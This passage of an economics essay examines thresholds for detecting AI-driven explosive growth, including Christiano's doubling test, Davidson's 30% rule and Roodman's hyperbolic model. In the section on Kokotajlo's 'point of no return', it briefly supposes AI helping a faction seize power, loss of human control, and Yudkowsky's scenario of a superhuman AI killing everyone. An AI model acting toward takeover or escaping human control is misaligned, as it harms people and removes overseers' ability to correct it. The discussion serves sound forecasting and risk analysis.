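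A short boom rarely doubles world product, so this boom would not have counted in a test that requires a full doubling. Such a test can also compare each doubling with earlier ones without assuming a single ancient growth rate. Its results still depend on the estimates of ancient world product, because these determine the calculated length of the early doublings.

### Christiano's test

Christiano proposed the best-known test of this kind in 2018, when writing about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within one year, and over some complete eight-year interval before it first doubled within two. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, so the first prediction fails if growth goes from 3% to 100%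 a year without spending long enough at rates in between.

In its general form, the test requires that whenever output doubles in n years, it has already completed a doubling in 4n years or less. Under smooth acceleration with scale exponent B, the doubling before an n-year doubling takes 2^B × n years. This is about 1.5n for B = 0.55 and 2n for B = 1, both well within the limit. A smooth trend fails only if B is above 2. A sudden jump to a growth rate more than four times as high also fails.

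AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to history, using estimates of world product that come mostly from De Long. It found two exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BCE, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, output doubled in 6,000 years, and it had probably never before doubled in as few as 24,000. AI Impacts was less sure of this case because the records are so sparse.

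World product passes the test even during the Industrial Revolution. Its doubling time fell from about 600 years to 200, 100 and then 40, never by more than a factor of three at once. Britain alone also passes, since its growth rate rose only a little over threefold after 1781. A one-off transition can therefore pass if it raises the growth rate less than fourfold, so passing does not show that growth followed a smooth trend.

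### Would faster early growth remove the exceptions?

Both exceptions fall in the period with the weakest data. Kremer's table has only four population figures for the seven thousand years from 10,000 to 3000 BCE.

The doubling between 4000 and 3000 BCE would not be an exception if output had also doubled over the previous 4,000 years. That would require average growth of 0.017% a year, while population in Kremer's table grew about 0.012% a year over the same period. If incomes were flat, a starting population of 2.8 million in 10,000 BCE, instead of 4 million, would raise growth to the required rate. The lower figure is well within the range of published estimates, so an error in that one number could easily explain the exception.

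To pass the test, the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BCE must follow one that took at most 24,000 years, which requires growth of at least 0.0029% a year. AI Impacts extrapolated from the growth rate at the end of the hunting era and estimated that a doubling then would have taken about 45,000 years, which implies growth of 0.0015% a year. Doubling that rate would remove the exception, and the rate depends on Deevey's assumptions about how densely people lived.

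Some independent evidence supports an exception when farming began. The genetic study that Newberry cites found that population grew five times as fast after farming as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers, just above the test's fourfold limit. Slower growth in the hunting era, as in Hanson's series, would make the exception clearer. A sharp change around the start of farming is plausible, but these data cannot establish that growth sped up more than fourfold.

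AI Impacts also discusses a near miss. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, then declined over the following century, so the later doubling had a precedent.

Any earlier doubling counts as a precedent, so an ancient boom can affect the test long afterwards. In Kremer's table, population doubled between 1000 and 500 BCE. If output did too, no later doubling that took 125 years or more could be an exception. The population doubling comes from the atlas's round estimate of a "doubling in 500 years", so a guess could determine the test's result for more than two thousand years.

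The underlying calculations also need checking. In May 2020, AI Impacts added a note that its spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong".

### Thresholds based on growth rates

Other common thresholds use a growth rate, usually over one year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as world product growing by more than 30% a year. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth of about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

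Cotra has also defined transformative AI as software that would cause a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. This definition concerns what AI could do, so AI could meet it even if slow adoption kept actual growth at 3%.

Output that collapses and recovers can briefly grow very fast. Suppose world product falls from 100 to 70 in a war and returns to 95 the next year. The 36% growth in the recovery year is above Davidson's threshold, although output is still below its prewar level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, avoided this problem by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. In this example, output would have to exceed 130.

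A single jump in output could still meet their definition. One of their arguments for explosive growth is that rapid automation could cause a large surge in output that may be temporary. If output rose 35% in one year and then went back to growing 3% a year, it would meet the threshold without a lasting increase in growth.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, who wrote *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), use a lower threshold, for productivity instead of total output. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that produce it) to at least three to five times its historical average.

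A threshold that identifies a transformation by productivity growth of three to five times the historical average depends heavily on the period used for that average. Suppose productivity normally grows 1% a year and world product 3%. Productivity growth of 3–5% would then raise output growth to about 5–7%, before any extra investment. But if the average came from England between 1600 and 1810, when Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew 2% per decade, the threshold would be only 0.6–1% a year, which is no higher than ordinary modern productivity growth.

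The next table compares the thresholds, assuming current growth of 3% for output and 1% for productivity.

| Threshold | Baseline | Output growth required | Could a rebound meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Earlier doublings of output | 19% a year for four years | Yes, after output has halved |
| Cotra: 20–30% growth, driven by AI | Current growth | 20–30% a year | Only if AI drives the recovery |
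| Davidson: growth above 30% | None, as the figure is fixed | Over 30% in a year | Yes, after a fall of about a quarter |
| Erdil and Besiroglu: output above 130% of its previous maximum | Highest past output | Over 30% above the old peak | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: three to five times normal productivity growth | Historical average productivity growth | About 5–7% a year | Yes, if measured over a single year |

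None of these thresholds uses the ancient growth rate when applied to the present, unless someone chooses a very long historical average for productivity. So a claim that AI will make growth ten times as fast as it is now does not depend on whether ancient growth was 0.02% or 0.1% a year.

Short recoveries can also mislead researchers who apply similar thresholds to the past. Davidson notes that growth in Roodman's data passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE, did not pass 0.3% until 1400, and passed 3% early in the twentieth century. The 1400 crossing came at the start of a century of recovery from the Black Death. Population growth fell to 0.08% a year in the seventeenth century, so output growth was probably below 0.3% again by then.

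At 0.3% a year, world product takes about 230 years to double. The first doubling at least that fast since 1 CE ran from about 1570 to 1765. Requiring a full doubling therefore puts the start of the faster period nearly two centuries later, when recovery from the plague is a much weaker explanation.

### Requiring three doublings in a row

A full doubling could still come from a single surge, so a stricter rule might require the faster pace to last through several doublings. None of the thresholds above requires this. In Hanson's model, each past growth mode raised output a few hundredfold, or about eight doublings, which offers a historical standard for how long a mode lasts. But Hanson was describing the past and did not propose this as a test for identifying a new mode.

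The following rule is an illustration, not a published proposal. Growth counts as having entered a faster regime once output has doubled three times in a row, each time in less than a quarter of the doubling time implied by the ancient baseline. Three doublings multiply output by eight, so a recovery could meet the rule only if output had first fallen by at least seven-eighths.

The tests use Christiano's list of successive doublings since 1 CE. He based the list on De Long's series without the adjustment for new kinds of goods, because he trusted that version more for comparisons with the distant past.

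| Doubling time | Year the doubling ended |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1000 |
| 600 years | 1570 |
| 200 years | 1765 |
| 100 years | 1860 |
| 40 years | 1900 |
| 40 years | 1940 |
| 20 years | 1960 |
| 15 years | 1975 |
| 20 years | 1995 |

With a baseline doubling time of 1,000 years, each of the three doublings must take less than 250 years. The 600-year doubling was too slow, but the next three took 200, 100 and 40 years, so the rule confirms faster growth in 1900. The next table repeats the calculation for other baselines.

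| Baseline doubling time | Baseline growth per year | Each doubling must take less than | Doublings that qualify | Year confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 years | 0.12% | 150 years | 100, 40, 40 | 1940 |
| 690 years | 0.10% | 173 years | 100, 40, 40 | 1940 |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 250 years | 200, 100, 40 | 1900 |
| 2,000 years | 0.035% | 500 years | 200, 100, 40 | 1900 |
| 3,470 years | 0.02% | 868 years | 600, 200, 100 | 1860 |

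The ancient growth rate and the acceleration ratio calculated from it both vary sixfold across the table, but the year of confirmation varies by only 80 years. Rates between about 0.03% and 0.085% a year, which include most of the plausible values for the years 1 to 1500, all give 1900 as the year of confirmation. Rounding 0.08% up to the common figure of 0.1% delays confirmation by 40 years, to 1940.

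The rule is also fairly robust to an error in the estimate for 1 CE. Suppose output in that year was 50% higher than De Long estimated. The first doubling then ends around 1480 instead of 1000, and the next three take roughly 240, 100 and 60 years. With a 2,000-year baseline, the rule confirms faster growth in about 1885, only fifteen years earlier than with De Long's estimate. In Roodman's series, the same error would raise the first millennium's acceleration ratio about twentyfold.

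This stability comes mostly from the modern data. Doubling times fell so far after 1765 that the later doublings qualify under almost any ancient baseline. The rule can therefore show that growth became much faster and stayed faster, but not whether it accelerated gradually or suddenly. It is also a poor guide to when the change began, because the qualifying run starts in 1000, 1570 or 1765, depending on the baseline.

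Choosing three doublings is also somewhat arbitrary. With a 1,000-year baseline, a rule requiring eight doublings, in line with Hanson's modes, would confirm the acceleration only around 2015. By Hanson's figures, farming brought slightly fewer than eight doublings before industry took over, so such a rule might never have confirmed farming as a growth mode.

### The cost of waiting

People who want a warning of faster growth need a rule that confirms a change soon enough for them to act on it, though a delay of a century matters little to historians. The table shows how long confirmation would take at different growth rates.

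| Growth per year | One doubling | Three doublings | Eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 70 years | 188 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 22 years | 58 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8 years | 21 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 3 years | 8 years |

The delay is shorter when growth is faster, but much more can happen in each year of it. At 30% a year, the world economy would be eight times as large by the time a three-doubling rule confirmed the change. A one-year threshold would detect the change seven years earlier but would also count temporary surges.

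The natural baseline for a future acceleration is modern growth. Output now doubles in about 23 years, so each qualifying doubling would have to take less than 5.7 years, which requires growth of about 13% a year. Three doublings at that pace would take 17 years. Recent doublings have taken much longer. The last three in Christiano's list took 20, 15 and 20 years, and the latest in Roodman's series took 19.

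Official statistics could add to the delay. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarizes work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that GDP misses free digital goods and many improvements in quality. The introduction also describes Ben Jones's analysis of bottlenecks, in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would take time even with unlimited machine intelligence.

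Some bottlenecks could prevent a second doubling altogether. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can make and half on goods it can't, and always want the two in equal amounts. If the price of the first kind falls to a tenth, the same money buys 1.8 times as much of both. If it falls to a ten-thousandth, the money buys only about twice as much, because the other goods take nearly all of it. However cheap the first kind becomes, this simple economy can't double more than once.

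Economists call such limits Baumol effects. Erdil and Besiroglu describe models in which these effects keep growth modest even when automation is nearly complete. A rule that requires three doublings would correctly classify such an economy as not having entered a lasting regime of faster growth, but it would not show that AI had transformed half of what people buy.

### Could the decisive change come before faster growth?

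Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on AI Impacts' historical check, argues that world product is the wrong quantity to watch. He is most concerned with a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come years before or after growth speeds up.

Loss of control and faster growth would both result from advances in AI, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, yet it might help a political faction take power. Speeding up the whole economy could require years of designing products and building factories. Political and military change can be faster. Kokotajlo notes, for example, that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Governments might also keep their best systems secret instead of selling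 them.

Christiano's test could therefore mislead in either direction. Output might double over four years before it doubles in one, even though the point of no return had already arrived abruptly. Or people might have years of warning from weaker AI systems, but slow adoption could delay their economic effects until much more powerful systems arrived. Output growth might then jump from 3% to 300% a year and fail the test, even though AI had improved gradually.

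Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world product didn't grow really fast until around 1850. A critic replied that growth was already unusual well before 1700. Britain's population grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, while world population growth rose from 0.09% to 0.18%.

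Kokotajlo answered that world output had grown at least 0.14% a year in several earlier periods, so people at the time could have mistaken the new growth for noise or recovery. The critic thought this overlooked how long the growth had lasted. A population growing 0.14% a year doubles in five centuries. If world population had grown at that rate from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, it would have risen more than 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates imply a rise of only about fiftyfold. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his objection less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world product, because growth should speed up there first.

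That concession weakens the historical example but not the main objection, which depends on how AI develops. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expected growth to stay near its existing trend until a superhuman AI killed everyone, so no four-year doubling would come first. Christiano argued that slightly weaker AI would transform the economy before extremely powerful AI arrived, because developers try to make each system useful.

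Yudkowsky objected that a technology can be almost complete and still have almost no effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was nearly finished but produced little power. He also expected regulation to delay the economic effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for instance, does little for output if approval takes most of the time.

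Even steady growth in AI's contribution could fail Christiano's test. According to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, this is because AI may remain a small part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. In a reply that appears to be his, Christiano tested this with a simple model that adds AI output to human output.

Suppose human output grows 3% a year and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of world output starts when AI produces about as much as humans do. Total output has grown about 2.2-fold over the previous four years, so the four-year doubling comes first. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only about half as much as humans. Total output has then grown only 1.7-fold over the previous four years, and the test fails. Under these assumptions, the four-year doubling comes first only if AI output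 grows less than about 3.2-fold a year.

The reply put the chance of failing the test at 40–50%, up from 30% when Christiano proposed it. Most of that probability was for outcomes near the dividing line, where the result could depend on how statisticians value AI research compared with other work. If humans and AI make each other more productive, output starts rising earlier and the four-year doubling is more likely to come first. Christiano considered this effect important, but his opponent thought it small enough to ignore.

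## Whether the ancient rate should change forecasts of faster growth

World product has accelerated over twelve thousand years, but income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Forecasts reach explosive growth this century if they extend the long world record, but not if they extend the American one.

According to Roodman, the conventional forecast is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Poorer countries also stop growing unusually fast once they catch up with richer ones, as Japan did. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth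 century and included no questions about explosive growth.

American growth has also been a little less steady than one average suggests. Davidson estimates that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900. If that figure holds for the United States, growth there averaged only about 1.3% a year from 1820 to 1900. Growth therefore probably sped up during the nineteenth century and then stopped speeding up.

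### Falling behind the trend since 1960

Roodman measured how far world product has departed from his accelerating trend. For each date, his fitted model gives a range of likely outcomes based on the previous observation, and he recorded the percentile of actual output within that range. The 50th percentile is a typical outcome. From 1960 to 2019, the percentile fell with every new observation.

That run has seven observations. If the model were right, the percentiles would be independent, and seven would fall in descending order only one time in 5,040. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody predicted the run in advance. But the four latest observations, from 1990 to 2019, were also all low in Roodman's harder test, which uses only the data from before each date.

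Growth since 1960 has fallen far short of what a scale exponent of 0.55 implies. World product has doubled about three times, which should have tripled the growth rate. Instead, growth slowed, and the doubling time lengthened from about 15 years in 1960–1975 to 19 years in 2000–2019.

The latest figures don't show a recovery. In *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Geng and Liu (2026) give the IMF's October figures as 3.5% growth in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The IMF expects growth in 2027 to slow in the advanced economies as a group but to rise from 3.7% to 4.4% in the developing and emerging economies, so the ABC News headline that economies will slow that year is true only of the advanced group.

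War has held growth down this year. The IMF estimates that disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz could take up to 0.9 percentage points off world growth. Growth would be 4.0% if all of that were added back, whereas Roodman's trend, which reaches infinity in 2047, implies nearly 9% by now. The IMF also says an AI boom has offset some of the damage. That boost comes largely from investment and demand for computer hardware, so it isn't evidence that AI has begun to replace labour across the economy.

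Roodman doesn't know whether the slowdown is permanent or a "century-scale pause". Economic theory doesn't settle the question because it explains steady growth surprisingly badly. In most models where research drives growth, the growth rate stays constant only if one parameter has an exact value, which is B = 0 in the growth equation.

Davidson thinks the following explanation for steady growth in income per person is about 75% likely to be right: ideas have become harder to find, but exponential growth in the number of researchers has roughly offset this. If so, growth in income per person should slow as population growth does. Roodman points out that American population growth has already fallen from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without slowing income growth. Davidson's explanation is consistent with this, because a rising share of people doing research can make up for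 slower population growth until the share stops rising, as it eventually must.

### How AI could restart the old feedback loop

Davidson's case for explosive growth draws on both the ancient acceleration in growth and its modern steadiness. In his account, output, population and ideas reinforced one another until about 1880, much as in Kremer's theory. Then families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, which ended this feedback.

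World population growth peaked in 1968, which fits the later slowdown in world product. A rival explanation is that ideas became too hard to find in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this in several growth models. With realistic difficulty in finding ideas, growth still accelerated if population kept rising with output. Without that link, growth stopped accelerating even when ideas were much easier to find. He concluded that falling birth rates were probably the main cause, but he remains uncertain.

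If AI could do people's jobs, an economy could again use its output to add workers, by building more AI. Suppose, as a simplification, that machines can do every job and that $100 of machines produces $30 of output a year. People reinvest a quarter of that, or $7.50, while $5 of machines wear out, so the stock of machines grows 2.5% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, reinvestment rises to $15 and the stock grows 10% a year. Another doubling raises its growth to 25%.

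In today's economy, better technology raises output but does not keep raising the growth rate in this way, because there are soon too few people to operate the extra machines. The example has no such shortage. If technology improved by a steady 2% a year, it would double every 35 years, and after 70 years the stock of machines would be growing 25% a year. AI workers could also do research, and the stock would then reach that growth rate sooner.

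Partial automation has weaker effects. In one model Davidson discusses, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and keeping growth high requires continual further automation. He thinks explosive growth would need AI that greatly speeds up the automation of a very wide range of tasks, in both research and production.

Davidson puts the probability of growth above 30% a year at some point this century at more than 10%. He gets there by combining two estimates:

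- a probability of more than 30% that people develop sufficiently advanced AI in time
- a probability of more than one-third that growth then explodes

Davidson drew on three sources for his first estimate. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave full automation a chance of about 30% or 60% by 2080, depending on how the survey worded the question. Cotra's draft report gave human-level AI a 70% chance by 2080, and Davidson's earlier study of comparable technologies gave it about 15%. All three sources predate today's AI models. Someone who now thinks such AI is 90% likely by 2100, but keeps Davidson's other estimate, should put the chance of explosive growth at 30% or more. Without such AI, Davidson expects growth to slow down.

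### Bottlenecks, and growth by constant amounts

Much of the disagreement is now about the second estimate, because Baumol effects, slow experiments and regulation could all hold growth back. Davidson had considered such obstacles and thought it less than 50% likely that any of them would prevent 30% growth.

Some of his reasons are better than others. He notes that China's economy grew 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, so 30% would be only about three times as fast. But China was largely adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. He also points out that people run businesses that grow 30% a year, but a single business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, which the world as a whole can't do.

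Davidson adds that one country could be enough if it removed its obstacles, even if others kept theirs. That is plausible eventually, but at first a country producing a quarter of world output would have to more than double its output in a year to raise world growth from 3% to 30%.

The economist Thomas Philippon raised a different problem in 2022, arguing that productivity grows by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 every year, it grows 2% in the first year but only 1% a year once it reaches 200, 50 years later. If the growth equation were applied to productivity instead of output, B would then be −1.

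On this view, even a very large improvement in research would bring only a short burst of fast growth. If productivity stood at 100 and AI raised its yearly gain from 2 to 20, productivity would grow 20% in the first year, but annual growth would fall to about 10% after five years and about 5% after fifteen.

If productivity rose by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, Davidson's mechanism would still accelerate growth, but more slowly. In the example of an economy run by machines, the output of $100 of machines would rise by 60 cents every year instead of by 2%, and the stock of machines would take 150 years rather than 70 to reach 25% growth. Whether AI speeds up research would therefore matter much more.

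Philippon's pattern of constant yearly gains also can't extend far into the past. A quantity that stands at 100 and had always risen by 2 a year would have been zero fifty years ago. The yearly gain must once have been much smaller, so it has increased before. Evidence of constant gains in recent decades can't rule out another increase.

### Forecasts that extend the long record

A different ancient baseline matters most to someone who expects the accelerating trend to resume. In the growth equation, the number 1 divided by the growth rate falls by B every year. The wait for faster growth is therefore

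years = (1/current growth rate − 1/future growth rate) / B

The table applies this to the four ancient baselines compared earlier, using the two-point estimate of B for each. It shows how long growth would take to reach 30% a year, starting from either the IMF's 3.1% or the conventional forecast of 2.5%.

| Ancient baseline | B | Wait from 3.1% growth | Wait from 2.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.42 | 68 years | 87 years |
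| 0.10% | 0.48 | 60 years | 76 years |
| 0.05% | 0.58 | 50 years | 63 years |
| 0.02% | 0.72 | 40 years | 51 years |

Starting from 3.1% in 2026, growth would reach 30% between about 2066 and 2094. Assuming an ancient growth rate one-seventh as high brings the date forward by less than three decades.

The assumed modern growth rate affects these forecasts more than the ancient rate does. According to Davidson, Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of 30% growth, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. That fit implies growth of about 6.6% in 2019, whereas output grew 3.7% a year on average from 2000 to 2019. Keeping B at 0.55 but starting from 3.1% growth in 2026 moves the date to about 2079. These dates are of little use unless acceleration resumes, because growth has not risen with output for sixty years.

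Roodman uses the model more cautiously than its median date might suggest. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he recommended adding a little of it to a conventional forecast, because even a small weight makes extreme growth more likely. The hyperbolic model gives about a 90% chance of 30% growth by 2065. If a forecaster gives that model a weight of 5% and a forecast of slow growth 95%, the combined chance is about 4.5%, and with a 10% weight on the hyperbolic model it would be about 9%.

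Roodman adds that any such mixture makes the expected value of future output infinite. This is correct within the model but a poor guide to decisions, because the expected value is infinite whether the weight is 5% or one in a billion. The probability is more useful, and it depends mainly on how much the forecaster trusts the model. Changing the ancient figures moves the model's dates by only a few years.

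Garfinkel doubts the smooth trend, but he doesn't think that giving it up would make another acceleration unlikely. He thought that someone fully convinced that growth comes in jumps should put the probability of another jump above 50%, based on the two so far, with farming and with industry. The exact figure would depend on what that person believed before looking at the record.

A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the cases observed. A faster era followed hunting and another followed farming, so the rule gives a chance of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, that one will follow industry. A more sceptical forecaster might add a second imaginary failure, which lowers the chance to 60%. Both figures are the chance that another jump ever happens, with no estimate of when.

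The chance of another jump by 2100 depends heavily on whether jumps are equally likely in every year or in every doubling of output. Two jumps have occurred in the roughly 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE, or one every 6,000 years. At that rate, the chance of another between 2026 and 2100 is about 1%. Output doubled about 15.5 times over the same period, which is one jump for every 7.75 doublings. If growth stays near 3%, output will double about three more times by 2100, which gives a chance of about one in three.

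The ancient figures hardly affect either result. Raising all the early output estimates, as Roodman did in his robustness test, lowers the number of doublings from 15.5 to about 14 and increases the chance from about 34% to 37%. Two jumps are too few to show which way of counting is right, and a jump would not necessarily take growth above 30%.

Christiano thinks each doubling of world output carries a substantial chance of acceleration, though decades of slow growth have, in his view, made stagnation more likely. He summarizes his forecast from history as "maybe, maybe not", and told Garfinkel that it would stay the same even if he changed his mind on every point they disputed.

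Christiano thinks history mainly shows that growth can change, which weakens the usual assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. The Industrial Revolution shows such a change under any plausible ancient growth rate. He still thinks renewed acceleration is the most likely outcome, whether past growth came in revolutions or followed a smooth trend. He looks at current technology to judge when it might happen.

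### Forecasts that rest on a mechanism

Christiano's example of how AI could speed up growth does not depend on ancient data. Suppose an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. Once it makes up 10% of world product, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and about 10 a year or two later. The forecast depends on how quickly the automated part grows and how much it still relies on people.

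The same is true of much of Davidson's argument. Many of his models describe growth since 1900 and also predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers easily enough. He uses the ancient record as evidence that the feedback loop between output and ideas has accelerated growth before. If better data showed no acceleration in farming societies, the loop would look less powerful, and he might lower his estimate of the probability that growth explodes once the AI exists. Cutting that estimate from one-third to one-quarter would reduce his overall probability of explosive growth from 10% to 7.5%. Doubling the probability of getting the AI in time would instead raise the overall probability from 10% to 20%.

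Holden Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion on Cold Takes. His best guess is that the historical data fit an accelerating trend reasonably well, though ambiguously. If the data turned out not to fit, he would still expect AI that automates research to cause explosive growth, because most growth models imply it, but he would consider the overall case somewhat weaker.

Karnofsky also uses history to answer people who demand unusually strong evidence for transformative AI because it would break a pattern of constant growth. He argues that a series of growth modes is enough for this reply, although a smooth acceleration would support it better. He says little about a one-off transition, which is a harder case for him because there would be no earlier pattern of repeated jumps to point to. Davidson argues that anyone who uses a one-off transition to rule out explosive growth has to explain why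 growth could jump once but never again.

A one-off transition could provide such an explanation if it came from something that can happen only once, such as land becoming less important in production. Labour might be a similar constraint, which AI could remove as coal helped to remove the constraint of land. Judging whether labour is such a constraint requires evidence about how well machines can replace people, which estimates of growth in the first millennium don't provide.
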